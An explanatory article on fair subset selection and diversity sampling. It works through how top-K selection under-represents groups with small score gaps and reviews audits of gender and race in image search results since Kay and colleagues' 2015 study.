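# Fair subset selection and diversity sampling: from biased search results to web-scale training data

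## What is fair subset selection, and why can choosing the best scores leave groups out?

Fair subset selection means choosing a limited number of items from a larger pool so that they score well and include set numbers from each social group. The items may be job applicants, students, documents or photographs. Some papers use the narrower term fair top-k selection for picking k candidates with "appropriate proportional representation" of minority or historically disadvantaged groups (Cai, 2026, *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*). Standard settings include job portals, university admissions and online search, all named in *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Celis, 2021). The same problem arises when engineers filter an enormous collection of web images to choose training data for a model.

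An image search engine may have 10,000 photographs that could answer the query "office worker" but room for only 100 on the page. The size of the pool is N and the number chosen is K, so here N is 10,000 and K is 100. Every photograph has a utility, a score for how much it adds to the page. In the image search described in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* (Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2024), a model converts the query and each photograph into lists of numbers. The utility is the cosine similarity of the two lists, a measure of how nearly they point in the same direction.

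Top-K selection means taking the K items with the highest utility and ignoring everything else. Let $w_i$ be the utility of item $i$, and let $x_i$ equal 1 if item $i$ is in the selection and 0 if it is not. Top-K selection then solves

$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i = K, \quad x_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

The solution is as simple as it sounds: sort the photographs by score and keep the first 100.

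### Floors and ceilings

The sum above gives each photograph the same utility whatever else is on the page. Representation depends on the whole page, because one photograph cannot be balanced between men and women. Drosou, Jagadish and colleagues write in *Diversity in Big Data* that a person can judge the relevance of a single document or the aptitude of a single applicant, but can judge diversity only with respect to other documents or applicants. Any requirement for the page as a whole therefore has to be added to the top-K formula as a separate condition.

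The usual condition is a pair of limits for each group. A group here is the set of items that share a value of a protected attribute such as gender or skin tone, and p is the number of groups. The floor $L_g$ is the smallest number of items from group $g$ that the selection may contain, and the ceiling $U_g$ is the largest. The constrained problem is

$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i = K, \quad L_g \le \sum_{i \in g} x_i \le U_g \ \text{ for } g = 1, \dots, p, \quad x_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

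Mehrotra and Celis use this form, and Stoyanovich, Yang and Jagadish describe it in words in *Online Set Selection with Fairness and Diversity Constraints*. That paper also notes that, without limits, choosing the K items with the largest total score is the same as choosing K items so that no rejected item outscores an accepted one. With limits, a floor can put a photograph on the page ahead of one with a higher score, so only the total still makes sense as a goal.

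Floors and ceilings usually start from a target share, the proportion of the selection that a group is meant to have. Equal representation gives every group the same share, while proportional representation matches each group's share of the pool. Oesterling and colleagues allow any reference population, such as a national census. The choice of target is a question of values, and the formula works the same way with any of them. K times the share is seldom a whole number, so Stoyanovich and colleagues round down for the floor and up for the ceiling. If a group makes up 12.5% of the pool and the page holds 100 photographs, the limits are 12 and 13. Wider limits are often acceptable. In their example, few people would call a class of 407 women and 414 men discriminatory, although an exact split would be 410 and 411. A floor of one per group is also possible but risks tokenism, so they suggest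 a higher minimum, such as five, where there is room for it.

The limits can be met only if the floors add up to no more than K, the ceilings add up to at least K, and each group has enough items in the pool to reach its floor. Limits on each attribute separately can still leave out people with a particular combination of attributes. A page of 100 photographs can show 50 women and 50 men, and 50 people with lighter skin and 50 with darker skin, yet include no women with darker skin. Limits on the combinations would prevent this, but Oesterling and colleagues point out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes and soon exceeds the number of places.

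### A page to look at and data to train on

A selected subset can be the output itself or a diverse sample for training a predictive model. Drosou and colleagues draw this distinction when setting the scope of their survey, which covers diversity in the output.

On a results page or a shortlist, people see the selection itself. The number of items chosen, K, is small, so every place counts and a missing group is easy to notice. On a shortlist, the items are also people who gain or lose an interview. In a training set, K may be in the hundreds of millions, and hardly anyone will look at the chosen items one by one. Utility there means quality as training material, and representation matters because it affects what the model learns. For a page, a balanced selection is the goal itself, but experiments are needed to find out whether a balanced training set leads to a balanced model. The constrained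 problem has the same form in both cases, and in both, taking only the highest scores can leave groups out.

### What a small gap in scores does at the top

Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 photographs show people from one group and 2,000 show people from another. Scores in the larger group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores in the smaller group follow the same curve shifted down to a mean of -0.5. This gap is modest. If we pick one photograph at random from each group, the one from the smaller group has the higher score about 36% of the time.

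The top 10% of the pool scores above about 1.21. That cut-off is 1.21 standard deviations above the larger group's mean and 1.71 above the smaller group's, so under the normal curve 11.4% of the larger group and 4.4% of the smaller group score above it. Since 4.4% of 2,000 is 88, the smaller group gets 88 of the 1,000 places, or about 9%, although it makes up 20% of the pool. The same steps for other cut-offs give these figures.

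| Part of the pool chosen | Bar | Larger group's chance | Smaller group's chance | Smaller group's share of the winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | -0.10 | 53.9% | 34.4% | 14% |
| Top tenth | 1.21 | 11.4% | 4.4% | 9% |
| Top hundredth | 2.26 | 1.18% | 0.29% | 6% |
| Top thousandth | 3.04 | 0.12% | 0.02% | 4% |

So on a page of 100 results, the smaller group gets about 6 places. Its share of the pool would give it 20.

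The gap between the two groups is half a point in every row, and only the place on the curve changes. At a score of $t$, the height of the larger group's curve divided by the height of the smaller group's is $e^{0.5t + 0.125}$. At a score of 0, the curves are almost equally high, with a ratio of 1.13. The ratio rises to about 2.1 at a score of 1.21 and about 3.5 at 2.26. Each additional point of score multiplies the ratio by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65.

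Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, derive the general rule. If $D$ is the ratio of the two groups' chances of selection, $\Delta$ the gap between their means in standard deviations, and $t$ the bar, then for high bars

$$\ln D \approx t \rho \Delta + \text{a constant}.$$

The remaining letter, $\rho$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the score tracks the quantity it is supposed to measure. A noisy score has a low $\rho$ and produces a smaller ratio, because random error lifts some members of the lower-scoring group above the cutoff. When the groups differ in the measured quantity itself, a more accurate ranking therefore makes the ratio worse, which explains the paper's title. The paper's simulation used two groups of 10,000, a gap of 0.5, a perfectly accurate score and room for 5% of the population. The chance of being selected was 7.4% in the higher-scoring group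 and 2.6% in the lower-scoring group.

The ratio of the two chances is the right measure for studying who appears on a page, because the page's make-up depends only on that ratio and the sizes of the groups. One can object that the ratio exaggerates, since in the table above it rises from 2.6 at the top tenth to 4.1 at the top hundredth, while the difference between the chances shrinks from 7 percentage points to 0.9. Moon and colleagues reply that when places are scarce every group's chance is small, so differences will look small however one-sided the system is.

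*Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off* (Sackett, De Corte and Lievens, 2009) tabulates the same arithmetic for hiring tests. If minority applicants score half a standard deviation lower on average, an employer who hires 10% of majority applicants hires 3.8% of minority applicants, and one who hires 1% of majority applicants hires 0.2% of minority applicants. The paper also shows how much a single round of hiring can vary. If 300 people, 60 of them from the minority, apply for 30 jobs, a proportional result would be six minority hires. With the same gap in average scores, the employer hires two or fewer minority applicants about half the time and none about 6% of the time, and reaches six in 4% of cases.

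Real scores are less tidy than bell curves, but they show the same pattern. Moon and colleagues ranked 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency by a risk score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.443 for families served by inner-city teams and 0.385 for families in the outer city. Inner-city families had a 9.1% chance of being in the riskiest 5%, compared with 3.2% for outer-city families. These two figures are rough because the top 5% is only about 29 families. Their data on American breast cancer patients are much larger, covering more than 135,000 people. The predicted risk of death averaged 0.418 for Black patients and 0.325 for White patients, and their chances of being in the top 5% were 8.8% and 4.5%. Which group is over-represented depends on the score, and selection may bring help or unwelcome attention.

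In one image search, *FairCLIP* (Wang, Zhang and Sang, 2022) used CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching text with images, to search a large collection of celebrity faces for "a photo of a smart person". The average similarity to the query was 0.41 for men and 0.40 for women, yet 89 of the first 100 results were men. The importance of that 0.01 difference depends on its size relative to the spread of the scores, and the first 100 images from such a large collection lie far out in the tail.

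A single query chosen as an illustration is weak evidence about typical queries. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more broadly by searching 1,000 everyday photographs with captions from which they had removed any mention of gender. For each caption they compared each gender's share of the top 100 with its share of the collection, and recorded the larger of the two deviations on a logarithmic scale. The average over captions was between 0.17 and 0.24 for three models, meaning one gender was over- or under-represented by a factor of about 1.2. The two-group example comes to 0.82 on the same scale at the top tenth, so ordinary captions produce a much milder skew, though loaded words like "smart" can produce a worse one.

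How under-represented a group becomes also depends on the shape of the score distribution. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, study quantities such as citation counts, where a few people have enormous totals and the chance of exceeding a value $t$ falls off as a power of $t$. Dividing all of one group's values by the same factor then reduces its chance of exceeding any high threshold by the same proportion, so under-representation is no worse at the top hundredth than at the top tenth. The steep decline in the table occurs with bell curves and similar thin-tailed distributions, so predicting under-representation for a particular score requires looking at its distribution.

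### Where the gap comes from

A half-point gap can arise in several ways. The pool may be skewed before anyone scores it. One group's photographs may be fewer, blurrier, or more poorly captioned because of who uploaded them and how. If a group has fewer items but similar scores, top-K selection reproduces the pool's imbalance without adding to it on average. If its items also match the query less well, its share of the selection will usually be even smaller than its share of the pool.

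A group may be left out because the scoring is biased. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, both groups have the same distribution of true quality, but a hiring committee divides its estimate for every member of one group by a factor greater than 1 and then picks the K candidates with the highest estimates. Or the groups may really differ in the quantity measured, as the breast cancer patients do in predicted risk, for reasons unrelated to the selection.

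Sorting uses only the scores, so two pools with identical scores yield identical selections, whatever the history behind them. A group can also be underrepresented when the groups have the same average score. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) consider two groups of equal quality whose scores are unbiased but noisier for one group, perhaps because the judges have less experience with it. When fewer than half of the candidates are selected, the group with the more precise scores is selected at a lower rate. If both groups have an average score of 0, a cutoff of 2 selects 2.3% of a group with standard deviation 1 and 4.8% of a group with standard deviation 1.2. The extra selections from the noisier group are mostly due to errors that happened to raise their scores.

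The effect of a minimum quota on quality depends on why the groups' scores differ. Suppose the page of 100 photographs must include at least 20 from the smaller group. The cutoff score for the larger group rises from 2.26 to 2.33, the cutoff for the smaller group drops to 1.83, and about 14 photographs from the smaller group replace ones from the larger group. If the scores are correct, the average quality of the page falls from 2.61 to 2.57. If the half-point gap between the groups is entirely scoring error and their photographs are equally good, the same quota raises the true average from 2.64 to 2.67. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a similar result for the Rooney Rule, the American football league's requirement that teams interview at least one minority candidate for a head coaching job. In their model, the rule improves the expected quality of the finalists when the bias is above a threshold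 and lowers it when the bias is below. The threshold depends on how many candidates the group has and how unequal talent is. Emelianov and colleagues find that equal selection rates always improve average quality in their single-stage model, where noise is the only flaw in the scores.

A classic test for bias in selection compares how the winners from each group turn out. If one group's winners do better, that group probably faced a higher bar. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates how large this difference could be when few candidates are likely to succeed. If scores are raised by 0.7 for one group and lowered by 0.7 for the other, on a scale where the spread of true quality is 1, the disfavoured group's winners succeed 34% of the time and the favoured group's 18%. But Arbuzov also shows that the test can mislead. If scores are noisy and the groups differ in average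 quality, the winners who only just clear the bar will differ in quality even with no bias.

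## Did the field begin with biased image search?

One recent account of the field's history begins with image search. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) present a method for balancing the captioned images that train models such as CLIP. In their review of earlier work, they write that diversity sampling, or fair subset selection, goes back to "early observations in search" that choosing data for maximum utility leaves minorities under-represented. The only paper they cite for those observations is *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015).

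That sentence implies an empirical claim, that Kay and colleagues observed selection by utility pushing minorities out, and a historical one, that research on fair selection grew from this observation. We can check the first by reading their paper closely and the second by looking at what search researchers were doing before 2015.

### Counting women in search results

In the first of four studies, Kay and colleagues compared the percentage of women in image search results for each occupation with the percentage working in it, as published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They removed occupations that make poor search terms, such as "Miscellaneous media and communication workers", and those that people usually name by gender, such as tailor and seamstress, which left 96. Between 26 and 29 July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 Google Images results for each one. Three workers on Mechanical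 Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the gender of the people in every image, and the researchers used the majority label.

Kay and colleagues then dropped more than half of the 96 occupations, leaving 45. A search for "dishwasher" mostly returned machines, and "baker" returned people with the surname Baker. Pictures of hairdressers usually included the client. Many firefighters were dark silhouettes in uniform, and the labellers often could not agree on their gender. The mix of genders and ethnic groups in the remaining 45 occupations did not differ significantly from that in the Bureau's full list of 535, although a test on 45 occupations would miss a modest difference.

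Their main result concerns an occupation in which exactly half the workers are women. They fitted a logistic regression, a model of the logarithm of the odds that an image shows a woman. If images matched the workforce, the log odds for such an occupation would be 0. The estimate was -0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.45 to -0.07. The odds are therefore $e^{-0.26}$, or about 0.77 women for every man, and the share of women is

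$$\frac{0.77}{1 + 0.77} \approx 43.5\%.$$

Kay and colleagues round this to "about 45%" and give an interval of 38.9% to 48.2%. The interval excludes 50%, so the shortage of women is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

They also looked for stereotype exaggeration, where a job with 75% men has more than 75% men in its pictures, but the evidence for it is weaker. They compared two curves. In the one they call stereotyped, the log odds in the images rise in a straight line with the percentage of women in the job, which produces an S-shape when plotted as percentages. In the other, the log odds in the images follow the log odds in the job. The S-shape fitted better, but a formal test of the difference gave p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The better fit also doesn't measure how much exaggeration there is, because the non-stereotyped curve exaggerates too if its slope is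 above 1 (a slope of 1.5 turns 75% men into 84%).

If both effects are real, they add up in jobs held mostly by men and roughly cancel in jobs held mostly by women. The University of Washington, where Kay and Munson worked, published figures for individual occupations in its summary of the study. Women were 11% of the people in the results for "CEO" and 27% of American CEOs. They were 25% of the authors pictured and 56% of actual authors. Women were overrepresented among telemarketers, at 64% of those pictured and 50% of those in the job. For nearly half of the occupations, including engineer, pharmacist and nurse practitioner, the two percentages were within five points of each other. Kay told the university that he was surprised at "how good the image search results were". The small average shortage of women thus combines many accurate results pages with a few that were far off.

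### What the pictures looked like and how people reacted

A page of image results can have the right number of women and still portray them badly. Many of the female construction workers in the results were models in revealing costumes, which Kay and colleagues called the "sexy construction worker problem". Their second study used the top eight images of men and the top eight of women in each occupation. At least three Mechanical Turk workers rated each image on eight adjectives, including professional, competent, sexy and inappropriate. Raters found people of an occupation's majority gender slightly more professional, competent and trustworthy, and slightly less inappropriate. The images of the minority gender may really have been caricatures, or the raters' own stereotypes may have made a woman on a building site seem less professional to them, but the study could not separate these explanations.

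The third study tested what users prefer. Kay and colleagues built artificial results pages of eight images by re-ranking the real results. Each occupation had up to seven versions: all men, all women, an even split, Google's proportions, the workforce's proportions, and the last two with men and women swapped. Participants saw one version per occupation, picked an image to illustrate the job in an imaginary business presentation, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the whole page matched the search term.

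Participants tended to choose images that fitted the stereotype, even after Kay and colleagues controlled for the adjective ratings. The model's coefficient for the share of workers with the same gender as the person pictured was 0.928 (p = 0.02). In a job with 90% men, that coefficient alone gives a picture of a man about twice the odds of being chosen as a picture of a woman. When rating whole pages, participants also preferred more men for male-dominated jobs and more women for female-dominated ones. For a job with equal numbers of men and women, their ratings of an all-male page and an all-female page did not differ significantly (p = 0.38), so they showed no general preference for men. Male and female participants judged the pages in much the same way.

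In the last study, participants first estimated the percentage of women in various occupations. Questions about education, growth and prestige hid the purpose. These first estimates were good and tracked the labour statistics closely, with an R² of 0.72. Two weeks later the same people saw a manipulated results page, chose an image from it, and immediately answered the questions again. With all quantities written as proportions, the fitted equation was

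$$\text{later estimate} \approx 0.074 + 0.803 \times \text{first estimate} + 0.070 \times \text{share of women on the page}.$$

Kay and colleagues conclude that the page accounted for about 7% of a person's later opinion. In one line of their introduction, they describe this as a shift in estimates of about 7%, and Ulloa and colleagues repeat that version in *Representativeness and face-ism* (2022), a study of gender bias in image search. It is easy to misread, because according to the equation, a page would have to change from no women to all women to raise the estimate by 7 percentage points. Raising the share of women in the "CEO" results from 11% to 27% would raise it by about one point. The effect was statistically reliable (p < 0.01), but it was measured moments after a single viewing. Kay and colleagues cite research on television known as cultivation theory to suggest that repeated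 exposure could add up, but they did not test this.

### Did the ranking cause the shortage?

Kay and colleagues state that they did not investigate the cause of the skew. Women could be scarce in the results because few photographs on web pages show them, or because of how Google ranks those photographs. Separating these causes requires knowing the make-up of the pool, but the study had only the selected images and the labour statistics. In the case of authors, two different pools could have produced the same page of results. If 25% of all the photographs of authors on the web show women, a ranking that ignores gender would produce the page that Kay and colleagues saw, and top-K selection added nothing to the imbalance. If 56% show women, the ranking cut their share by more than half.

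Showing that choosing by utility reduces a group's share requires comparing the selection with the pool. Zhao and colleagues, whose test with everyday captions appears in the previous section, made that comparison in a paper published ten years after Kay's and found a mild skew.

The word "minorities" in the origin claim does not fit either. Kay and colleagues counted only men and women. They used ethnicity to check that their 45 occupations resembled the full list, but did not label it in the images. Women are the minority in some jobs and the majority in others, so on a stereotyped page of results for nurses, the missing group would be men.

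The preference study is more informative about utility, because search engines learn partly from their users. In *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches*, an audit for the Pew Research Center, Lam, Wojcik and colleagues (2018) point out that clicks on particular images may make those images appear more relevant to the algorithm. If an engine scores images by how likely people are to choose them, the stereotype becomes part of the utility. Picking the highest-scoring images would then exaggerate the stereotype by adding men to the page for engineers and women to the page for nurses.

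Such a ranking would not produce a shortage of women in the results for a job with equal numbers of men and women, since participants had no detectable preference for men in that case. Yet Kay and colleagues found a shortage for such jobs. User preference is therefore an unlikely cause, and the stock of available photographs seems a more plausible one. This inference is tentative because the study estimated the general preference for men or women with a wide margin of error.

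The findings also create a conflict for search engine designers, since the page users rate highest may mislead them most. Kay and colleagues discuss pages that keep the stereotype, match the workforce or split evenly, and recommend none of the three.

### Search diversity before 2015

Search researchers had worked on diversifying results for years before anyone measured how many women appeared in them. According to Drosou and colleagues, the main motive for diversity research in text search was ambiguous queries. Their example is "jaguar", which could mean the animal or the car. An engine that scores each document separately may fill the page with cars, leaving nothing for someone who wanted the animal.

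Drosou and Pitoura surveyed this research in *Search Result Diversification* (2010), five years before Kay's paper. They also describe a broader complaint, that results are too alike, as when a car buyer sees only models with similar features. The earliest method they know of for balancing relevance and variety, maximal marginal relevance, dates from 1998.

A method from 2009, which appears in both surveys, shows how the older aim works. Let $P(c \mid q)$ be the probability that a person who types the query $q$ has the meaning $c$ in mind, and let $V(i \mid q, c)$ be the probability that item $i$ satisfies a person with that meaning in mind. The method looks for the set $S$ of K items that maximises

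$$\sum_{c} P(c \mid q)\left(1 - \prod_{i \in S}\bigl(1 - V(i \mid q, c)\bigr)\right).$$

The product is the probability that no item on the page is useful to a user who means $c$. The whole expression is the probability that an average user finds at least one useful result.

Suppose 70% of people who type "jaguar" mean the car, 30% mean the animal, and the page has room for two results. Each result has an 80% chance of satisfying a person who wanted its subject. Two results about cars score $0.7 \times (1 - 0.2^2) = 0.67$, while one about each subject scores $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.80$, so the mixed page is better. If only 5% of people mean the animal, two results about cars score 0.91 and the mixed page still scores 0.80, so the animal loses its place. Because the method allocates places according to how many searchers have each meaning in mind, it can leave out a rare meaning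 entirely. Guaranteeing each meaning a minimum number of places would prevent that.

The two aims also serve different people. Covering both meanings of "jaguar" helps the person searching, while the share of women among pictures of CEOs affects the people the pictures represent and what everyone else believes about the job.

Some of the older research came close to the later concern. One example, which Drosou and colleagues take from a 2011 paper, shows top-K selection leaving people out by age. A user of a dating site may accept partners aged 20 to 40 but see only people aged 35 to 40 at the top of the list, because the ranking score correlates with other attributes. Drosou and colleagues add that people low in the list lose opportunities although they match the search.

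They also describe a 2009 algorithm by Munson, Zhou and Resnick for news sites that rank articles by readers' votes, where the largest bloc of voters can fill the front page. One of the paper's measures is proportional representation, meaning that each group's share of the page matches its share of the voters. Munson later became one of Kay's co-authors. The effect of score-based selection on minorities was already familiar from hiring, and the tables by Sackett and colleagues in the previous section also date from 2009.

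The origin claim therefore holds for only part of the field. Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions in Pixels*, date the literature on representational harm in image search from Kay's paper. Kay and colleagues measured a problem that people had mostly discussed through examples, and they showed that the pictures could influence beliefs. However, the methods for choosing a varied set came from text search and had a different purpose. For the history of fair subset selection, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues cite a survey by Drosou and colleagues, which was published two years after Kay's paper but does not list that paper among its 55 references. Kay's paper is better described as the first in a series of audits than as the origin of the selection problem.

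### Audits of occupations after 2015

Lam and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale between July and September 2018. They searched Google for 239 occupations, kept those for which most images showed a person doing the job, then dropped one of these because it had too few images. This left 105 occupations and more than 10,000 images. A computer program classified each face as male or female.

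Women were 40% of the people in the images and 46% of the workers in those jobs. They were under-represented in 57% of the occupations and over-represented in 42%. As in Kay's study, a few jobs accounted for much of the gap. In the ten worst cases, women's share of the images was on average 33 percentage points below their share of the workforce, compared with 12 points in the other 50 jobs where they were under-represented. Women were 10% of the people in the results for "chief executive" but 28% of chief executives in the workforce, almost the same gap as in 2013. The first woman also appeared later in the results than the first man, at position 3.7 on average compared with 2.0.

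The Pew audit found that image results were less gender-stereotyped than the actual workforce, the opposite of what Kay's audit found. In 38% of the occupations, at least 80% of the workers were of one gender, but only 21% of the results pages were that lopsided. Women were 9% of the plumbers in the pictures and 2% of real plumbers, and 15% of the truck drivers in the pictures and 6% of real truck drivers.

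Labelling errors could explain much of this. When Lam and colleagues checked the program against human coders on 996 of the images, it was right 88% of the time. If it mislabelled 12% of men and 12% of women, a job with 2% women would appear to have about 14%, which is more than the 9% reported for plumbers. The same errors would make the overall shortage look smaller, because they pull every percentage towards 50%. With that error rate, a measured 40% would mean a true share of about 37%. Kay and colleagues used human labels, so their study does not have this weakness.

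*An Image of Society* (Metaxa et al., 2021) examined race as well as gender, comparing image results for common occupations with the American workforce of 2020. An occupation with 50% women had 42% women in its search results, which was little improvement since Kay's study. An occupation with 22% people of colour, the same share as in the whole workforce, had 16% in its results. Women's share of the results was thus about a sixth lower than their share of the occupation, and the share for people of colour was more than a quarter lower. The audit supports the word "minorities" in the origin claim better than Kay's paper does, but it too compares results with the workforce and does not examine the pool of photographs.

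Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) ran the largest audit, *Online images amplify gender bias*. They took 3,495 categories of people, such as "neighbour", "friend" and "lawyer", from WordNet, a database of English words. In August 2020 they collected the top 100 Google images for each, and 6,392 human coders labelled the faces. The researchers then scored each category from -1 (all women) to 1 (all men). For the 685 occupations they could match to labour statistics, the average score was 0.15 in the images and 0.08 in the workforce, which corresponds to about 42.5% women in the images and 46% in the workforce.

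| Audit | Women in the jobs | Women in the images | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues, images from 2013 | 50% | 43.5% | Estimate for a job with equal numbers |
| Lam and colleagues, images from 2018 | 46% | 40% | Average over 105 jobs |
| Guilbeault and colleagues, images from 2020 | 46% | 42.5% | Average over 685 jobs |
| Metaxa and colleagues, workforce data from 2020 | 50% | 42% | Estimate for a job with equal numbers |

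Four teams with different job lists and labelling methods all found a modest shortage, between 3 and 8 percentage points, with no clear trend over seven years.

Guilbeault and colleagues also compared images with text. They measured how often each category occurs near words for men and words for women in more than 100 billion words from Google News. Over the 2,986 categories that they could measure in both media, the average lean towards men was 0.14 in the images and 0.03 in the text. The ratio between these averages calls for some caution, because the text score is not a head count but a measure of word patterns, rescaled to run from -1 to 1. The ranking of the categories does not depend on that rescaling, and it was similar in both media, with a correlation of 0.5. Part of the difference between the averages arises because a photograph of a doctor usually shows gender, which a sentence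 about a doctor can leave out.

### Beyond occupations

Labour statistics supply a baseline for searches on occupations. For the word "person", the baseline is about half men. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of each of 37 countries, through connections that made them appear to be there. Three months later they repeated the test in 52 countries. The share of men was higher in countries that scored worse on the World Economic Forum's Global Gender Gap Index. The correlation was 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second, so inequality accounted for about a quarter of the variation between countries. Men were about 90% of the results in Hungary and Turkey, 50% in Iceland and Finland, and 30% in Belgium.

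Kay and colleagues left the cause open, but a ranking rule that favours men everywhere cannot explain why Belgium and Hungary differ so much, because the same company's search engine produced all of the results. Local photographs and local users are more likely explanations. For the 30 countries in both rounds, the two sets of percentages had a correlation of 0.60 after only three months, so a figure for one country on one day is not very reliable.

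Vlasceanu and Amodio then tested whether such pages affect decisions. They showed 130 American participants search results for four jobs that most Americans do not know: chandler, draper, peruker and lapidary. Some pages had nine men for every woman and others had equal numbers. Before seeing the results, participants thought a man was more likely to hold any of these jobs. Afterwards, 58% of answers named a woman as more likely after an even page, and 31% did so after a page with mostly men. Participants who then chose between a male and a female applicant were also more likely to hire the woman after an even page.

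This effect is much larger than the one Kay and colleagues measured. The two kinds of page differed by 40 points in their share of women, and for a gap that size Kay's equation would predict a change of less than 3 points in the estimated share of women in a job. The questions were different, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but prior knowledge probably explains much of the difference. Kay's participants already had a good idea of how many nurses or engineers are women. Someone who has never heard of a peruker (a wig-maker) has only the pictures to go on, so it is reasonable to use them.

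In an experiment closer to everyday searching, Guilbeault and colleagues recruited a nationally representative sample of Americans, 423 of whom finished. Participants in two groups each looked up 22 occupations, one group searching for pictures on Google Images and the other for written descriptions on Google News. A control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women. Looking for pictures led to stronger gender associations than looking for text.

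Image generators can produce the same pattern, even though they don't select a page of results. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues asked Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, for a clip-art picture of a manager talking to a secretary, and the samples they show depict the managers as men and the secretaries as women. A few samples from one prompt illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is.

Researchers chose the queries for all of the search audits above. Gleason and colleagues instead used a browser extension to record the image searches of 643 Americans between August and December 2020. Of the 54,070 different queries recorded, only 1,481, about 3%, were open-ended searches for people, meaning that they did not name a person or specify gender or race. More than 30% of these open-ended searches were about fashion. Occupations, the subject of most audits, were not among the leading categories.

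The team collected Google and Bing results for the queries in August 2022, and paid workers labelled the people in the top 15 results for a sample of 220 queries. Women were slightly more common than men on both engines, but the difference was within the margin of error. This is consistent with the audits of occupations, since searches for outfits and for chief executives return different photographs. But it means that a shortage of women in pictures of jobs is poor evidence of a shortage in image search as a whole.

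The results skewed towards young and light-skinned people. More than 80% of the images showed people who looked 40 or younger. On a skin tone scale from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), about two thirds were at 3 or below. The skin tone labels were the least reliable in the study, because workers often disagreed and their answers varied with their own skin tone.

Users seem to compensate for some of this. Black participants were considerably more likely than others to include "Black" in their queries, and people refining a search were more likely to add a word for gender or race than people starting one.

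The size of the skin tone skew depends on the baseline. Gleason and colleagues could use the census as a baseline for gender and age. They found no accepted baseline for the skin tone scale, so they used its midpoint, 5.5, and the average for every category of query was significantly below it. But about 59% of Americans are White, according to the census figures in their paper, so a page that matched the population exactly might also average less than 5.5.

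## What share should each group get, and who decides?

Gleason and colleagues had to pick a baseline before they could measure how far image results leaned towards lighter skin. A selection algorithm needs the same decision in advance, because the floors and ceilings for each group are part of its input. Stoyanovich and colleagues assume that someone has set these limits before the optimisation starts, and they prove that their algorithm finds the highest total score the limits permit. The proof is equally valid for a careful limit, an arbitrary one, and a ceiling of zero that an employer sets to keep a group out, so the moral decision is made by the people who choose the limits.

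### Four targets for the same page

Suppose 20% of the people in an occupation are women, but a pool of 10,000 photographs has only 1,000 of women (10%) and 9,000 of men. The page has room for 100 photographs. Scores follow the same bell curve for both groups, with a standard deviation of 1, so ranking by score favors neither group.

A target equal to the group's share of the pool puts 10 women on the page. Top-K selection would give the same result on average here, so the target only guards against a ranking that makes the pool's imbalance worse.

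Matching the share of women in the occupation means selecting 20 women, and it gives viewers an accurate picture of who does the job. Someone must still decide which population to match, because one country's workforce may differ from the world's and from the people now training for the job.

Equal representation means 50 women. It requires no statistics, but the result depends on how the designer defines the groups. If the designer splits one age band into two, that band gets twice as many places as each of the others.

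A minimum presence rule guarantees a few women and fills the other places by score. With a minimum of five, the page would still have about 10 women on average, and the rule would change only the roughly 2% of pages where chance alone had left four or fewer. When there are more groups than places, Stoyanovich and colleagues suggest taking no more than one item from each group.

| Target | Women on the page | Lowest score accepted, women | Lowest score accepted, men | Average score |
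|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 5 | about 10 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Share of the pool | 10 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Share of the occupation | 20 | 2.05 | 2.37 | 2.65 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 1.64 | 2.54 | 2.46 |

Doubling the number of women lowers the average score by less than 1%, because the added photographs score almost as high as the ones they replace. Equal shares lower it by about 8%.

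Drosou and colleagues use the same 10% to show that fairness and diversity can conflict. If 10% of job applicants are women, giving men and women the same chance of selection keeps women at 10% of those hired, while making the hires as different from one another as possible may require 50%.

### Reasons for choosing one target over another

Kay and colleagues discuss three designs for image search. An engine could keep or exaggerate the stereotype, showing fewer than 20 women on this page. Users would probably rate the page highly, as they did in the experiments, but over time such pages could distort their idea of the job and discourage some people from entering it. An engine could instead match reality by showing 20 women. Kay and colleagues expect users to notice little difference, since the results in their study were already close to the labour statistics. The third design shows 50 women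 and 50 men, or close to it. The researchers expect users to rate balanced pages lower at first, and suggest that ratings might recover as people came to see the job as less gendered. They did not test this prediction.

Researchers measuring a problem can reasonably decline to choose among these designs, as Kay and colleagues do, but a search company has to choose, because if it sets no target, the pool and the ranking still determine how many women its page shows.

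Drosou and colleagues argue for diversity on ethical and practical grounds. The ethical reason is that a selection without variety shuts people out, while a diverse workforce, for example, spreads economic opportunity and social mobility. Varied selections also often work better. Search results of only one kind fail people with less common needs, and a diverse team may solve problems better. Drosou and colleagues allow for exceptions, since a range of opinions may not help settle a question of fact.

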